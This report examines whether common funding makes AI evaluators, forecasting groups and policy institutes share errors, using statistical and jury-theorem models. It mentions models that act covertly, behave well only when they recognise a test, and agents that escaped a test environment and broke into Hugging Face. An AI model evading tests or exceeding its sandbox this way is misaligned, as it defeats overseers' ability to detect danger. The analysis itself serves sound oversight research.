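# Whether a common funder makes AI evaluators, forecasting groups and think tanks correlated overseers

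## The question and the organisations it concerns

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, know far more about those systems than outsiders do. People who want to judge whether these companies are building AI safely therefore rely on outside organisations, many of them small nonprofits, that test AI models, forecast AI progress or advise governments on AI policy. This report calls these organisations "overseers".

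Many overseers depend on grants from the same few philanthropic sources. A common funder is a donor, or a group of donors acting on the same advice, that supplies a large part of the income of several overseers. If a common funder leads the organisations it pays to look for the same dangers and make the same mistakes, four reassuring reports on an AI model may provide little more assurance than one. If it has no such effect, the complaint about money is mostly a distraction. A list of grants can't settle the question alone, because it doesn't show how the funding affected the overseers' work.

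### The overseers

A third-party evaluator tests a developer's models or reviews its safety claims without being part of that developer. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Beth Barnes started it in 2022 after three years as a researcher at OpenAI, partly because she felt that a neutral third party should be developing the tests, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. METR says on its website that it studies AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, and whether developers are on track to lose control of them. Its older research measures what agents can do, from small code edits to autonomous AI research. More recently it has also studied whether agents might act in ways no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them if they did.

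Other evaluators have narrower specialities. Apollo Research tests whether models work covertly against their developers' intentions. SecureBio measures what models can do in biology.

Evaluators give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse the responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes. Some tests measure capability, such as whether a model could help someone hack a company or build a bioweapon. Others look for bad behaviour, such as a model lying or doing things it wasn't asked to do. Some reviews examine the company's safety procedures instead of the model. A bad result may lead the developer to add safeguards, disclose the behaviour or postpone a release, but no law requires the developer to hire an evaluator.

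Forecasting and data groups work less closely with the developers. The Forecasting Research Institute asks panels of experts and forecasters with strong tournament records how likely various AI milestones and harms are, and when they might occur. Epoch AI collects data on models, computing power and costs, runs benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and projects trends. Neither group judges particular companies. Their numbers matter because legislators, and evaluators choosing what to test next, can use them to estimate how soon a dangerous capability might arrive.

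Policy institutes turn such findings into proposed rules. RAND, an American research organisation that has long done defence work for the US government, now also employs AI security researchers. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, is a British nonprofit that grew out of a research group at Oxford. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is typical of this kind of work. It proposes that outside auditors with deep access to non-public information verify developers' safety and security claims. Its authors include staff of GovAI, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Epoch AI, though the paper states that authorship does not imply endorsement by their employers. Staff of these groups therefore write together, and the groups also draw on overlapping donors, which will make it harder to isolate the effect of funding later in this report.

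"Overseer" here describes how other people use an organisation's judgements, and the organisation may not claim the role itself. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* reproduces a statement in which METR once disowned it. METR wrote that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight, and that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude amounted to informal pilots. Other people's use of such judgements grew quickly in the autumn of 2026.

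### Why their judgements gained weight in autumn 2026

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for compulsory testing by qualified third parties. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he named four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then let two METR employees and a contractor investigate. CNBC (2026) reported that METR took no payment for the work.

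In September, Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to his company's systems. On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page voluntary accord at the White House that included working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". There was to be no federal regulation for the time being. California went further. Its governor signed two bills, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state register of AI auditors.

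The companies had their own reasons to welcome this. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the developers seemed to be seeking public favour, and a say in setting their own safety protocols, shortly before expected stock-market listings. These motives don't make the pledges empty, but they do mean that a favourable report from an outside evaluator had become valuable to the companies at a time when no federal regulator was ready to contradict it.

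The companies then delivered something narrower than Altman had promised. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six people from Apollo would spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to align or control them. Transluce got six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR would carry out two assessments around OpenAI's largest training run of a particular kind, one of alignment (whether the model does what its developers intend) and one of monitoring. Goodfire would analyse models during training, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement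 with four firms* notes that its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Critics focused on how much access the assessors had. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the partners were credible and the investigations valuable, but that the arrangement did not meet Altman's commitment.

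The division of labour deserves as much attention as the access. OpenAI gave each of its four assessors a different job, so they don't provide four opinions on the same question. Apollo's and METR's work overlaps somewhat, since both bear on whether models act against their developers. On much of the rest, the public will get only one assessor's judgement, with nobody in a position to contradict it or offset that assessor's habits of thinking.

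### The funders

An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has an obvious reason to please that developer. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described to CNBC an auditor's worry about issuing an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" Anthropic faced this problem in its first embedding arrangement. It chose and paid Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, but acknowledged that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also had a separate business relationship with Anthropic, under which it promoted the use of Anthropic's products.

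METR, by contrast, takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones, although it uses a lot of free access to their models. An organisation that refuses the industry's money has to find other funding, and few philanthropists will pay for this sort of work. The common funder is therefore partly a by-product of trying to stay independent of the developers.

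Four funding organisations recur. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, researches causes and recommends grants. Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, supplies most of the money that Coefficient Giving directs. By the unaudited count in *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, that money included about $336 million for AI safety research since 2017. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs funds that pool money from many donors, from which its staff make grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises rounds in which chosen evaluators recommend grants for donors to make. The main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* lists him as the source of one such grant from the 2025 round.

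In three of these four cases, someone other than the donor chooses the grants or helps choose them. Counting the donors on an overseer's website can therefore overstate or understate how varied its funding is, because ten donors may have followed one adviser, and one pooled fund may hold money from people who agree on little. METR's list includes the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, the British government's AI Security Institute, Longview's pooled funds and recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Coefficient Giving is not on it. The list ends with "many others" and omits each funder's share, so it can't show that METR has no funder in common with other overseers. It does rule out the simplest possibility, that one foundation openly funds them all.

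### Three different claims

People who worry about common funders may be making any of three claims: that the overseers study the same dangers (*shared focus*), that they get the same things wrong (*shared error*), or that they go easy on a developer in which their funder has a stake (*leniency*). One list of grants can seem to support all three, which is presumably why people confuse them.

An invented example shows how shared focus, shared error and leniency can occur separately. Two evaluators get most of their income from one donor, who owns shares in an AI developer. Both test whether the developer's new model would switch off the software that monitors it, which it would do 10 times in 100 in real use. One evaluator sets tasks that are too short and reports 4. The other uses scenarios that almost invite the model to misbehave and reports 16. They share a focus but not an error, so a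 reader who averages their reports gets the right answer. In a second version, the evaluators test different subjects, hacking and biology, but share the assumption that the model behaves in real use as it does under test. If the model can tell when it is being tested, both reports will be too reassuring for the same reason. In a third version, the subjects still differ and every test is accurate, but both evaluators show leniency by withholding results that would embarrass the donor's company until after the product launch.

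There is decent evidence that funders encourage shared focus. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for better tests of AI capabilities put relevance to global catastrophic risk first among the necessary criteria for a new benchmark. A grantee who meets that condition starts from a certain threat model, an account of what harm would occur, whose actions would cause it and through which steps. Even if all the resulting tests are excellent, harms outside the threat model go unexamined. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, similarly complained to the Associated Press that AI companies' own warnings push aside present dangers such as the military use of AI. The focus isn't uniform, though. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm alongside cyberattacks and stolen models.

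None of this is evidence that the organisations make the same errors, since groups with the same funder can study the same subject and reach different conclusions.

The leniency claim has some factual basis, since Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and Moskovitz took part in it. A stake gives a funder a motive, but showing that an overseer acted on that motive would require further evidence, such as the overseer softening a finding about Anthropic but publishing a similar one about a rival in full.

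### Agreement and dependence

Of the three, shared error bears most directly on whether several overseers protect better than one, and it is the hardest to see from outside. If two thermometers on a wall both read 26 degrees, the room may be warm, or it may be at 22 and the factory may have set both thermometers from the same faulty standard. The readings are the same in either case, and if the standard was faulty, a third thermometer from that factory would only add to the false confidence.

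To find out, you would carry both to a room whose temperature you know by some other means. Suppose the true figure there is 20 and one of them reads 24. If the instruments are independent, this tells you nothing about the other one. If they share a standard, you should bet that the other reads about 24 too. Dependence is whatever link remains between two judgements after you have allowed for the truth, and agreement by itself is no measure of it. The corresponding quantity for overseers is their error correlation: the degree to which two of them are wrong on the same questions and in the same direction, measured against what turned out to be true. (Instruments set from one *good* standard will also agree, and be right. A common source does its damage on the occasions when the source is wrong, which are also the occasions when you most wanted a second reading.)

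AI evaluators often have no case with a known answer against which to check their tests. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current AI systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of some very long-term goal. If several other evaluators came to agree with him, the reason might be that the models have no such goals, or that all the evaluators use tests that a model with such goals would recognise and pass. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam raised the second possibility when he wrote that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe they are unobserved. Mallen himself stresses how hard it is to generalise from the settings in which models are tested to other settings.

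Dependence, where it exists, can also come from sources other than a funder. Developers decide how much time every evaluator gets. SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, although a standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. If every evaluator is that rushed, all of them will tend to miss failures that take weeks to find, whoever funds them. METR disclosed that it works out of a research centre that also hosts staff of AI companies, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with such staff. Shared tools can also create dependence. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they left much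 of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers. If evaluators with separate donors relied on the same AI model for their analysis, they would share that model's blind spots.

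## Models of judges who share errors

Statisticians, political theorists and software engineers have each studied what a group of judges loses when its members make the same mistakes. The loss depends on the error correlation and on how people use the judgements. A legislator may average several forecasts, a company may delay a release if any one evaluator finds a danger, and a committee may follow the majority. The same correlation can do little harm in one of these cases and destroy the protection of having several judges in another.

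### Averaging estimates

Suppose several forecasting groups each estimate when AI systems will reach some capability, and a legislator averages the dates. Each estimate equals the true date plus an error. Over many questions, the errors average zero, every group's errors have the same variance s² (a measure of spread), and any two groups' errors have correlation r.

The error of the average is the sum of the n errors divided by n. Its variance has n terms of s², one for each judge, and n(n − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair of judges, all divided by n²:

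variance of the average = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

For m independent judges r is zero, so the variance of their average is s²/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number of judges, which is the number of independent judges who would be as informative as the correlated group:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) gives the formula m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where m is the number of independent judges that would be as informative as n equally accurate judges whose errors have pairwise correlation r. At r = 0.2, five judges are worth 5/1.8, or about 2.8, independent ones. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so when r = 0.2 no number of judges is worth more than five independent ones.

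| Judges | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 10 | 5 | 2 |

A fixed bias that all the judges share adds further error. If every group always guesses two years too early, the average is also two years too early, however many groups there are.

The formula also matters when choosing whom to add to a panel. Suppose you already have one judge with error variance s² and can add either of two others. One is equally precise, but her errors correlate with the first judge's at 0.8. The other has twice the error variance but makes independent errors. Averaging with the equally precise judge gives a variance of 0.90s², while averaging with the noisier one gives 0.75s², so the noisier judge is the better addition. More generally, lowering a panel's average correlation can improve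 its accuracy more than recruiting the most accurate individuals, a result that Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, trace to work by Hogarth in 1978.

The formula holds the quality of each judge fixed, but changes that make judges more correlated may also make each one more accurate. Suppose five groups with independent errors start to share data and methods, which halves each group's error variance but raises the correlation to 0.2. The variance of their average falls from 0.20s² to 0.18s², so the average becomes slightly more accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a similar trade-off when a group deliberates, since members' judgements grow more alike as they share their sources, but each member draws on a wider range of them. A funder that paid for better data could have the same mixed effect.

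In Clemen and Winkler's model, r is the correlation between judges' errors, so using a published correlation between their forecasts can mislead. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* forecast how many pages the magazine sold in each year from 1965 to 1978, all from the same five pieces of information. The average correlation between two people's forecasts was 0.60. Put into the formula, that would make the 13 worth 1.6 judges. But some of that correlation arises because everybody's forecasts rose and fell with actual sales. Thirteen perfect forecasters would have a correlation of 1 for this reason, even though they made no errors.

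In Broomell and Budescu's model of why judgements correlate, each expert takes a weighted average of some cues, such as medical tests or past prices, and adds some random error. The correlation between experts' judgements depends heavily on the correlation between the cues. Suppose two experts each look at a single, different cue. If the two cues correlate at 0.5 and neither expert makes random errors, their judgements also correlate at 0.5, so dividing up the evidence doesn't by itself make judges independent. If random error then doubles the variance of each expert's judgements, the correlation falls to 0.25, so careless judges can look more independent than careful ones even though they have no extra information.

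### Catching a danger

Averaging suits forecasts, but a safety test usually succeeds if at least one evaluator notices the problem. Suppose five evaluators examine an AI model, each misses a danger 20% of the time, and the developer holds the model back if any of them raises the alarm. The arrangement fails only when all five miss the danger. If their misses are independent, this happens 0.032% of the time (0.2⁵ = 0.00032).

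Now the five evaluators share a blind spot covering 5% of dangers. They all miss these dangers for the same reason, perhaps because they all use tests that the AI model can recognise as tests. Each evaluator still misses 20% of dangers overall, so the other 15 percentage points are its own mistakes, which fall within the remaining 95% of dangers.

- Outside the blind spot, each evaluator misses with probability 0.15/0.95 = 0.158.
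- The chance that a danger lies outside the blind spot and all five miss it anyway is 0.95 × 0.158⁵, or about 0.00009.
- The chance that all five miss is therefore 0.05 + 0.00009, or about 5.0%.

That is some 157 times the figure for independent evaluators, and almost all of it comes from the blind spot. This would be hard to predict from the pairwise correlation, which is only about 0.21. Two given evaluators both miss with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158² = 0.0737, compared with 0.2² = 0.04 if they were independent. The difference, 0.0337, is the covariance of their misses. Dividing it by the variance of a single evaluator's misses, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, gives the correlation.

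By the averaging formula, five evaluators with that correlation are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones. As detectors they are equivalent to only 1.9, because all five miss a danger 5% of the time, the same rate as 1.9 independent evaluators who each miss 20%. The detection figure is lower because once four of these evaluators have missed a danger, the fifth has a 99% chance of missing it too, compared with 20% if it were independent.

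Shared errors also affect how much a reader can infer from clean reports. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous and evaluators never raise false alarms. After one clean report, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 10% to about 2.2%. After five clean reports, it falls to about 1 in 28,000 if the evaluators are independent, but only to about 1 in 180 if they share the blind spot. The extra reports still help, but a reader who assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 150.

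The 5% depends on a blind spot that catches all five evaluators at once. Dangers might instead vary smoothly in difficulty, so that all five evaluators share a miss rate that differs from one danger to the next but still averages 20%. If that rate follows a beta distribution (a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1) with parameters 0.75 and 3, the pairwise correlation is again 0.21, but only about 1.2% of dangers get past all five. That is nearly 40 times the rate for independent evaluators and about a quarter of the rate with the blind spot.

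With the blind spot, making each evaluator more careful barely changes the chance that all five miss a danger. If each halves its mistakes outside the blind spot, its miss rate falls from 20% to 12.5%, but the chance that all five miss stays at 5.0%. Replacing one of the five with an outsider who lacks the blind spot lowers that chance to about 2.0%, even if the outsider misses 40% of dangers, independently of the rest.

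The effect of a shared blind spot also depends on how the developer combines the reports. If the developer holds the model back only when at least three of the five evaluators object, independent evaluators let through 5.8% of dangers and those with the blind spot let through 7.9%. The shared error makes majority voting only slightly worse, mostly because majority voting already loses much of the protection that independent evaluators could provide.

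### Juries and common causes

The Marquis de Condorcet published the best-known theorem about majority voting, his jury theorem, in 1785. It assumes that jurors choose between two answers, one of them correct, and that each juror is right with the same probability p, which is greater than one half, independently of the others. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is right rises as the jury grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. With p = 0.6, a single juror is right 60% of the time, a majority of five 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

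Hardly anyone believes that a large enough crowd is infallible, and the assumption usually blamed for that conclusion is that jurors judge independently. Secret voting doesn't guarantee independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that jurors who never influence each other can still be correlated because common causes affect them all, such as the same witness, the same concepts and methods, or even the heat in the room. If one juror turns out to be wrong, it is more likely that the witness was lying, and so more likely that the other jurors are wrong too.

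Judges' verdicts should be independent *given the truth*, as with the two thermometers, but nobody should want them to be independent outright. Suppose that half of all AI models are dangerous and that two evaluators each give the right verdict 80% of the time, making their mistakes independently. Both will call a model dangerous with probability 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34. If their verdicts were independent outright, the figure would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The first figure is higher because both evaluators respond to the same fact. Their verdicts could be independent outright only if at least one evaluator gave verdicts unrelated to whether the model is dangerous.

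Even that requirement is too strong when judges share evidence. Suppose both evaluators read the same incomplete log. Given that the model is dangerous, one evaluator's mistake makes the other's more likely, although neither has copied the other. If you fix both the truth and the contents of the log, the remaining difference between their verdicts reflects their separate readings of it. Independence at that level means they don't also misread the log in the same way.

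Early extensions of Condorcet's theorem tried to allow for moderate dependence between voters. Ladha's 1991 working paper *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes*, published as a journal article in 1992, modelled dependence through the correlations between pairs of voters and considered how free speech could keep them low. In such models, a jury usually still approaches certainty as it grows, provided the correlations are not too high, but it needs more members to reach the same accuracy as a jury of independent voters.

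Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, assume that the truth produces one shared body of evidence and affects jurors' votes only through that evidence. Whatever the evidence, each juror has a probability above one half of reading it as a perfect interpreter would, and jurors do so independently of one another once the evidence is fixed. Even this ideal reading is sometimes wrong, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair onto the scene of a crime. As the jury grows, the probability that the majority reaches the ideal reading approaches one, so the probability that the majority is right approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

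Suppose the evidence misleads in 10% of cases and each juror finds the ideal reading of it 70% of the time. One juror is then right in 66% of cases, and a majority of five is right in 77%. No jury, however large, can be right in more than 90% of cases. Five policy institutes that base their advice on one evaluator's report face the same kind of limit. A sixth institute reading the same report would help them interpret it, but only a separate investigation could raise that limit.

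Misleading evidence is only one of the common causes of jurors' errors. A juror with perfect evidence may still go wrong because everyone in the field learned the same faulty method. Treating all the common causes as fixed and applying Condorcet's theorem to what remains breaks his other assumption, that each juror is more likely to be right than wrong. Jurors may be right more often than not across all cases, but they are usually wrong in those where the witness lies or the method fails. Holding more of the common causes fixed makes independence more plausible, but makes it less plausible that jurors are competent in every situation.

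Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Epistemic democracy with defensible premises*, resolve this by assuming less competence. Jurors need only *tend* to be competent, meaning that situations in which each is right 70% of the time must be at least as common as situations in which each is right 30% of the time, and likewise for every other pair of probabilities that add up to 100%. Larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but they remain fallible. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches the share of situations that favour the truth plus half the share that favour neither answer. If 70% of situations favour the truth, 10% are neutral and 20% favour the wrong answer, even an enormous group will be right only 75% of the time.

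Larger groups do not necessarily do better. Kaniovski (2008) proves one theorem in which adding members to a positively correlated jury can make it worse until it passes a certain size, and another in which correlation has no effect on the jury's competence. The results differ because correlations between pairs of jurors do not determine the full pattern of joint votes, and each theorem assumes a different pattern. The two versions of the five-evaluator example differed for the same reason.

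### Programs written separately

Software engineers have tested independence by experiment, which is hard to do with juries. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without talking to each other, and the versions run in parallel, with the majority output taken as the result. If the versions fail independently, two will almost never fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describes an experiment in which 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. To be accepted, each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson used a different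 set of tests for each program so that a common set would not filter out common faults. They then ran every program on the same million inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had passed several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, the expected number would have been 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

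One shared fault was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at any one of them is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot about 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed this on a poor understanding of geometry and judged that no shared fault came from an ambiguity in the specification. One of their hypotheses was that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

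They cautioned that the experiment covered only one short program and that most of the programmers had little professional experience. They took the result to mean that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it doesn't work.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry test. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed.

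This result matters for overseers because redundancy helped, but much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. Three correlated programs were about three times as reliable as one. With independent failures, the average group of three would have failed less than once in the million inputs. Multiplying failure rates would therefore have overstated the benefit by a factor of several hundred.

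Mixing programming languages did surprisingly little to prevent joint failures. By Shape of Code's count, programs failed together on 429 inputs across the whole collection, on 426 when only the Pascal programs were considered, and on 424 for Python alone and for Rust alone. Nearly every joint failure would therefore have occurred with any one of the languages. Programs can differ in language and vendor and still fail on the same inputs, much as two institutes can differ in legal form and home country and still make the same assumption about how AI models behave.

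The two teams disagree about the cause. Ron and colleagues gave their agents the specification from the 1986 experiment word for word, and attribute many of the shared failures to its hard or ambiguous parts. Knight and Leveson found no ambiguity behind the faults they examined. According to Shape of Code, people often suspect the shared specification, but there is no known published study that tests this. Such a study would be useful here because many groups also work from a single funder's request for proposals.

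### Making judges differ on purpose

Keeping judges apart leaves the correlation between their errors to chance. Forced diversity instead requires them to use different methods. Its effect depends on how difficulty varies. Suppose half of all dangers involve hacking and half involve deception, and testing method A misses 10% of the hacking dangers and 50% of the deception dangers. An evaluator who uses it misses 30% overall.

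Two evaluators who use method A separately will both miss 1% of the hacking dangers (0.1²) and 25% of the deception dangers (0.5²), or 13% on average. If their misses were independent across all dangers, they would both miss 9% (0.3²). The extra four points are the variance of the miss rate between the two kinds of danger. Whenever some cases are harder than others for everyone, judges who use the same method will fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent, even if they never communicate.

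If the second evaluator instead uses method B, which misses 50% of the hacking dangers and 10% of the deception dangers, it still misses 30% overall, but both evaluators miss only 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of the dangers of each kind. The correlation between their misses falls from +0.19 to −0.19, and the pair does better than two independent evaluators. In general, the chance that both miss a danger is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of the two methods' miss rates across dangers. The covariance is negative when each method is strong where the other is weak.

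Littlewood and Miller (1989) developed this theory for software. They showed that versions built through different decisions are likely to behave differently, and they found the best way to allocate diversity between versions in certain systems where one working version is enough. They found no comparably simple rule for systems that need two out of three versions to agree. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extends the argument to hardware and concludes that forced diversity could in theory make components fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

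*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* treats negative covariance as less likely in practice than zero or positive covariance. In that case, according to the paper, building both versions by one method is the worst case. In the example, mixing methods A and B could never have produced more joint misses than the 13% from using one method twice. There is also a limit to how negatively correlated a whole group's errors can be, because the variance of an average can't fall below zero. With five judges, the pairwise error correlations cannot all be below −0.25.

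To be useful, a difference between AI evaluators would have to relate to whatever makes a danger hard to detect. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, five different sets of test questions may all miss the problem, while records of what the model did in real use might reveal it. Evaluators could gain less from disagreeing about almost everything else than from this difference in method.

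### From a correlation to its cause

In all of these models, the user supplies the correlation. The formulas give the same loss for a correlation of 0.2 whether it came from a funder, a textbook, limited access to the AI model or the difficulty of the subject. None of the experiments varied who paid the judges, so none can show that a common funder makes overseers err together. Any claim about how grants might do so needs separate evidence.

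Knight and Leveson's experiment also shows that the most visible link between people who make the same errors may not be the cause. Their programmers came from two universities, and in the preliminary analysis every common fault appeared in programs from both. Had all 27 students attended Irvine, an observer could have found the same kind of correlation and attributed it to the teaching there. An observer could likewise wrongly attribute two overseers' shared errors to their common funder, unless pairs of overseers with different funders served as a comparison.

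A funder can fairly be held responsible only for the correlation it adds. If five overseers would otherwise make independent errors, a funder that raises their correlation to 0.1 reduces the effective number of judges from 5 to 3.6. If shared evidence and hard problems have already raised the correlation to 0.2, a funder that raises it to 0.3 reduces the effective number from 2.8 to 2.3.

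## How grants could produce agreement without instructions

A funder can make overseers agree without telling them what to conclude. It may fund groups that already share its views, publish a list of subjects it will fund, or leave its grantees to guess what it wants to hear. These routes differ in which groups change and when, as do the rival explanations, in which the money has no effect.

Much of the published detail comes from Coefficient Giving, some of it written under its former name, Open Philanthropy. It has written at some length about its own influence, but a donor that wrote nothing on the subject could have just as much influence.

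### Choosing whom to fund

A selection effect is convergence that happens because groups with certain views get funded and survive, though no group changes its mind. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) takes its example from heart medicine. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and tested the drugs by counting deaths, which took years. Morganroth and Winkle counted irregular heartbeats instead, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good.

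Drug companies funded both Morganroth and Winkle. Morganroth recommended much the same methods after he took the money as before. After Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. During the 1980s, counting irregular heartbeats became the standard way to test the drugs, even among researchers without company funding. Then a large randomised trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people or more. Many company-funded researchers had leading roles in that trial, so selection by funders had not made them dishonest.

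Holman and Bruner then built a computer model in which money cannot corrupt anyone. Twenty researchers choose between treatment A, which works 50% of the time, and treatment B, which works 45% of the time. In each round, every researcher tests whichever treatment they believe is better, then updates that belief by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of their contacts. Each researcher starts with 50 to 100 trials per round. Researchers use different methods, so the same treatment can succeed more often for one researcher than for another.

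In each round, one researcher has a 2% chance of being replaced by a newcomer. The newcomer starts with random beliefs but copies the methods of an existing researcher, and is more likely to copy one who runs more trials. A company that sells B gives extra trials to anyone whose methods make B look sufficiently better than it is. If the 19 remaining researchers each run 75 trials, the newcomer has a 5.3% chance of copying any given one. If the company gives one of them 100 extra trials, the chance of the newcomer copying that researcher rises to 11.5%.

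In the simulations, company money made the researchers less likely to settle on the better treatment, and the effect grew with the amount. The money had no such effect when all the researchers used the same methods, because the company then had nobody to favour.

Adding an independent funder could make things worse. In one version, this funder supported everyone who ran more than 75 trials, including trials that the company had paid for. A researcher who would run 60 trials on her own would therefore qualify if the company paid for 20 more. The researchers did better when the independent funder ignored the company's trials. A second donor to AI overseers could make the same mistake by rewarding a strong track record that the first donor had paid for.

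The model assumes that the company backs the worse treatment and knows each researcher's bias exactly. A foundation that funds AI evaluators has no drug to sell, can't see their biases so clearly, and may well prefer the groups that are right. In that case, selection would spread a correct view. Either way, the field becomes less able to correct its funder.

Selection can also work through renewals alone. Suppose a funder supports 100 groups, half of which hold view A and half view B. View A might be that the main danger is losing control of AI systems, and view B that it is people misusing them. At the end of each grant, the funder renews 90% of the A-groups and 60% of the B-groups, and the rest close. After five rounds, the expected numbers are:

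- A-groups: 50 × 0.9⁵ = 29.5
- B-groups: 50 × 0.6⁵ = 3.9

About 88% of the survivors hold A, although nobody has changed their mind. The chance that two groups picked at random share a view has risen from about 50% to 79%. If the funder had a milder preference and renewed 90% of A-groups and 85% of B-groups, A's share after five rounds would be only 57%.

The result also depends on who replaces the groups that close. If new groups fill every gap and split evenly between the two views, A's share reaches 73% after five rounds and never passes 80%. If they adopt views in the same proportions as the surviving groups, A's share reaches 88% after five rounds and keeps rising. Even a fair reviewer could produce the unequal renewal rates, because if A is right, B-groups may do less useful work and so be dropped more often.

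If selection produces the agreement, a group's views should predate its grants and stay the same afterwards, while the mix of groups changes over several grant cycles as some close, shrink or never start. A survey of the groups that exist today would not show this change.

Some evidence suggests that sharing a funder's outlook helps applicants. In a call for AI governance proposals that closed in January 2026, Coefficient Giving told applicants that familiarity with its broad perspective would probably improve their chances, though it expected many strong applicants to disagree with most of its staff. In an early essay on "hits-based giving" (accepting many failures for a few large successes), Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the people it found most helpful on an unusual issue would tend to share its view of that issue. It listed safeguards, such as disclosing relationships and looking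 for the best counter-arguments, but declined to put extremely high weight on avoiding intellectual bubbles. These statements make selection by outlook plausible but don't show how strong it is.

### Setting the questions

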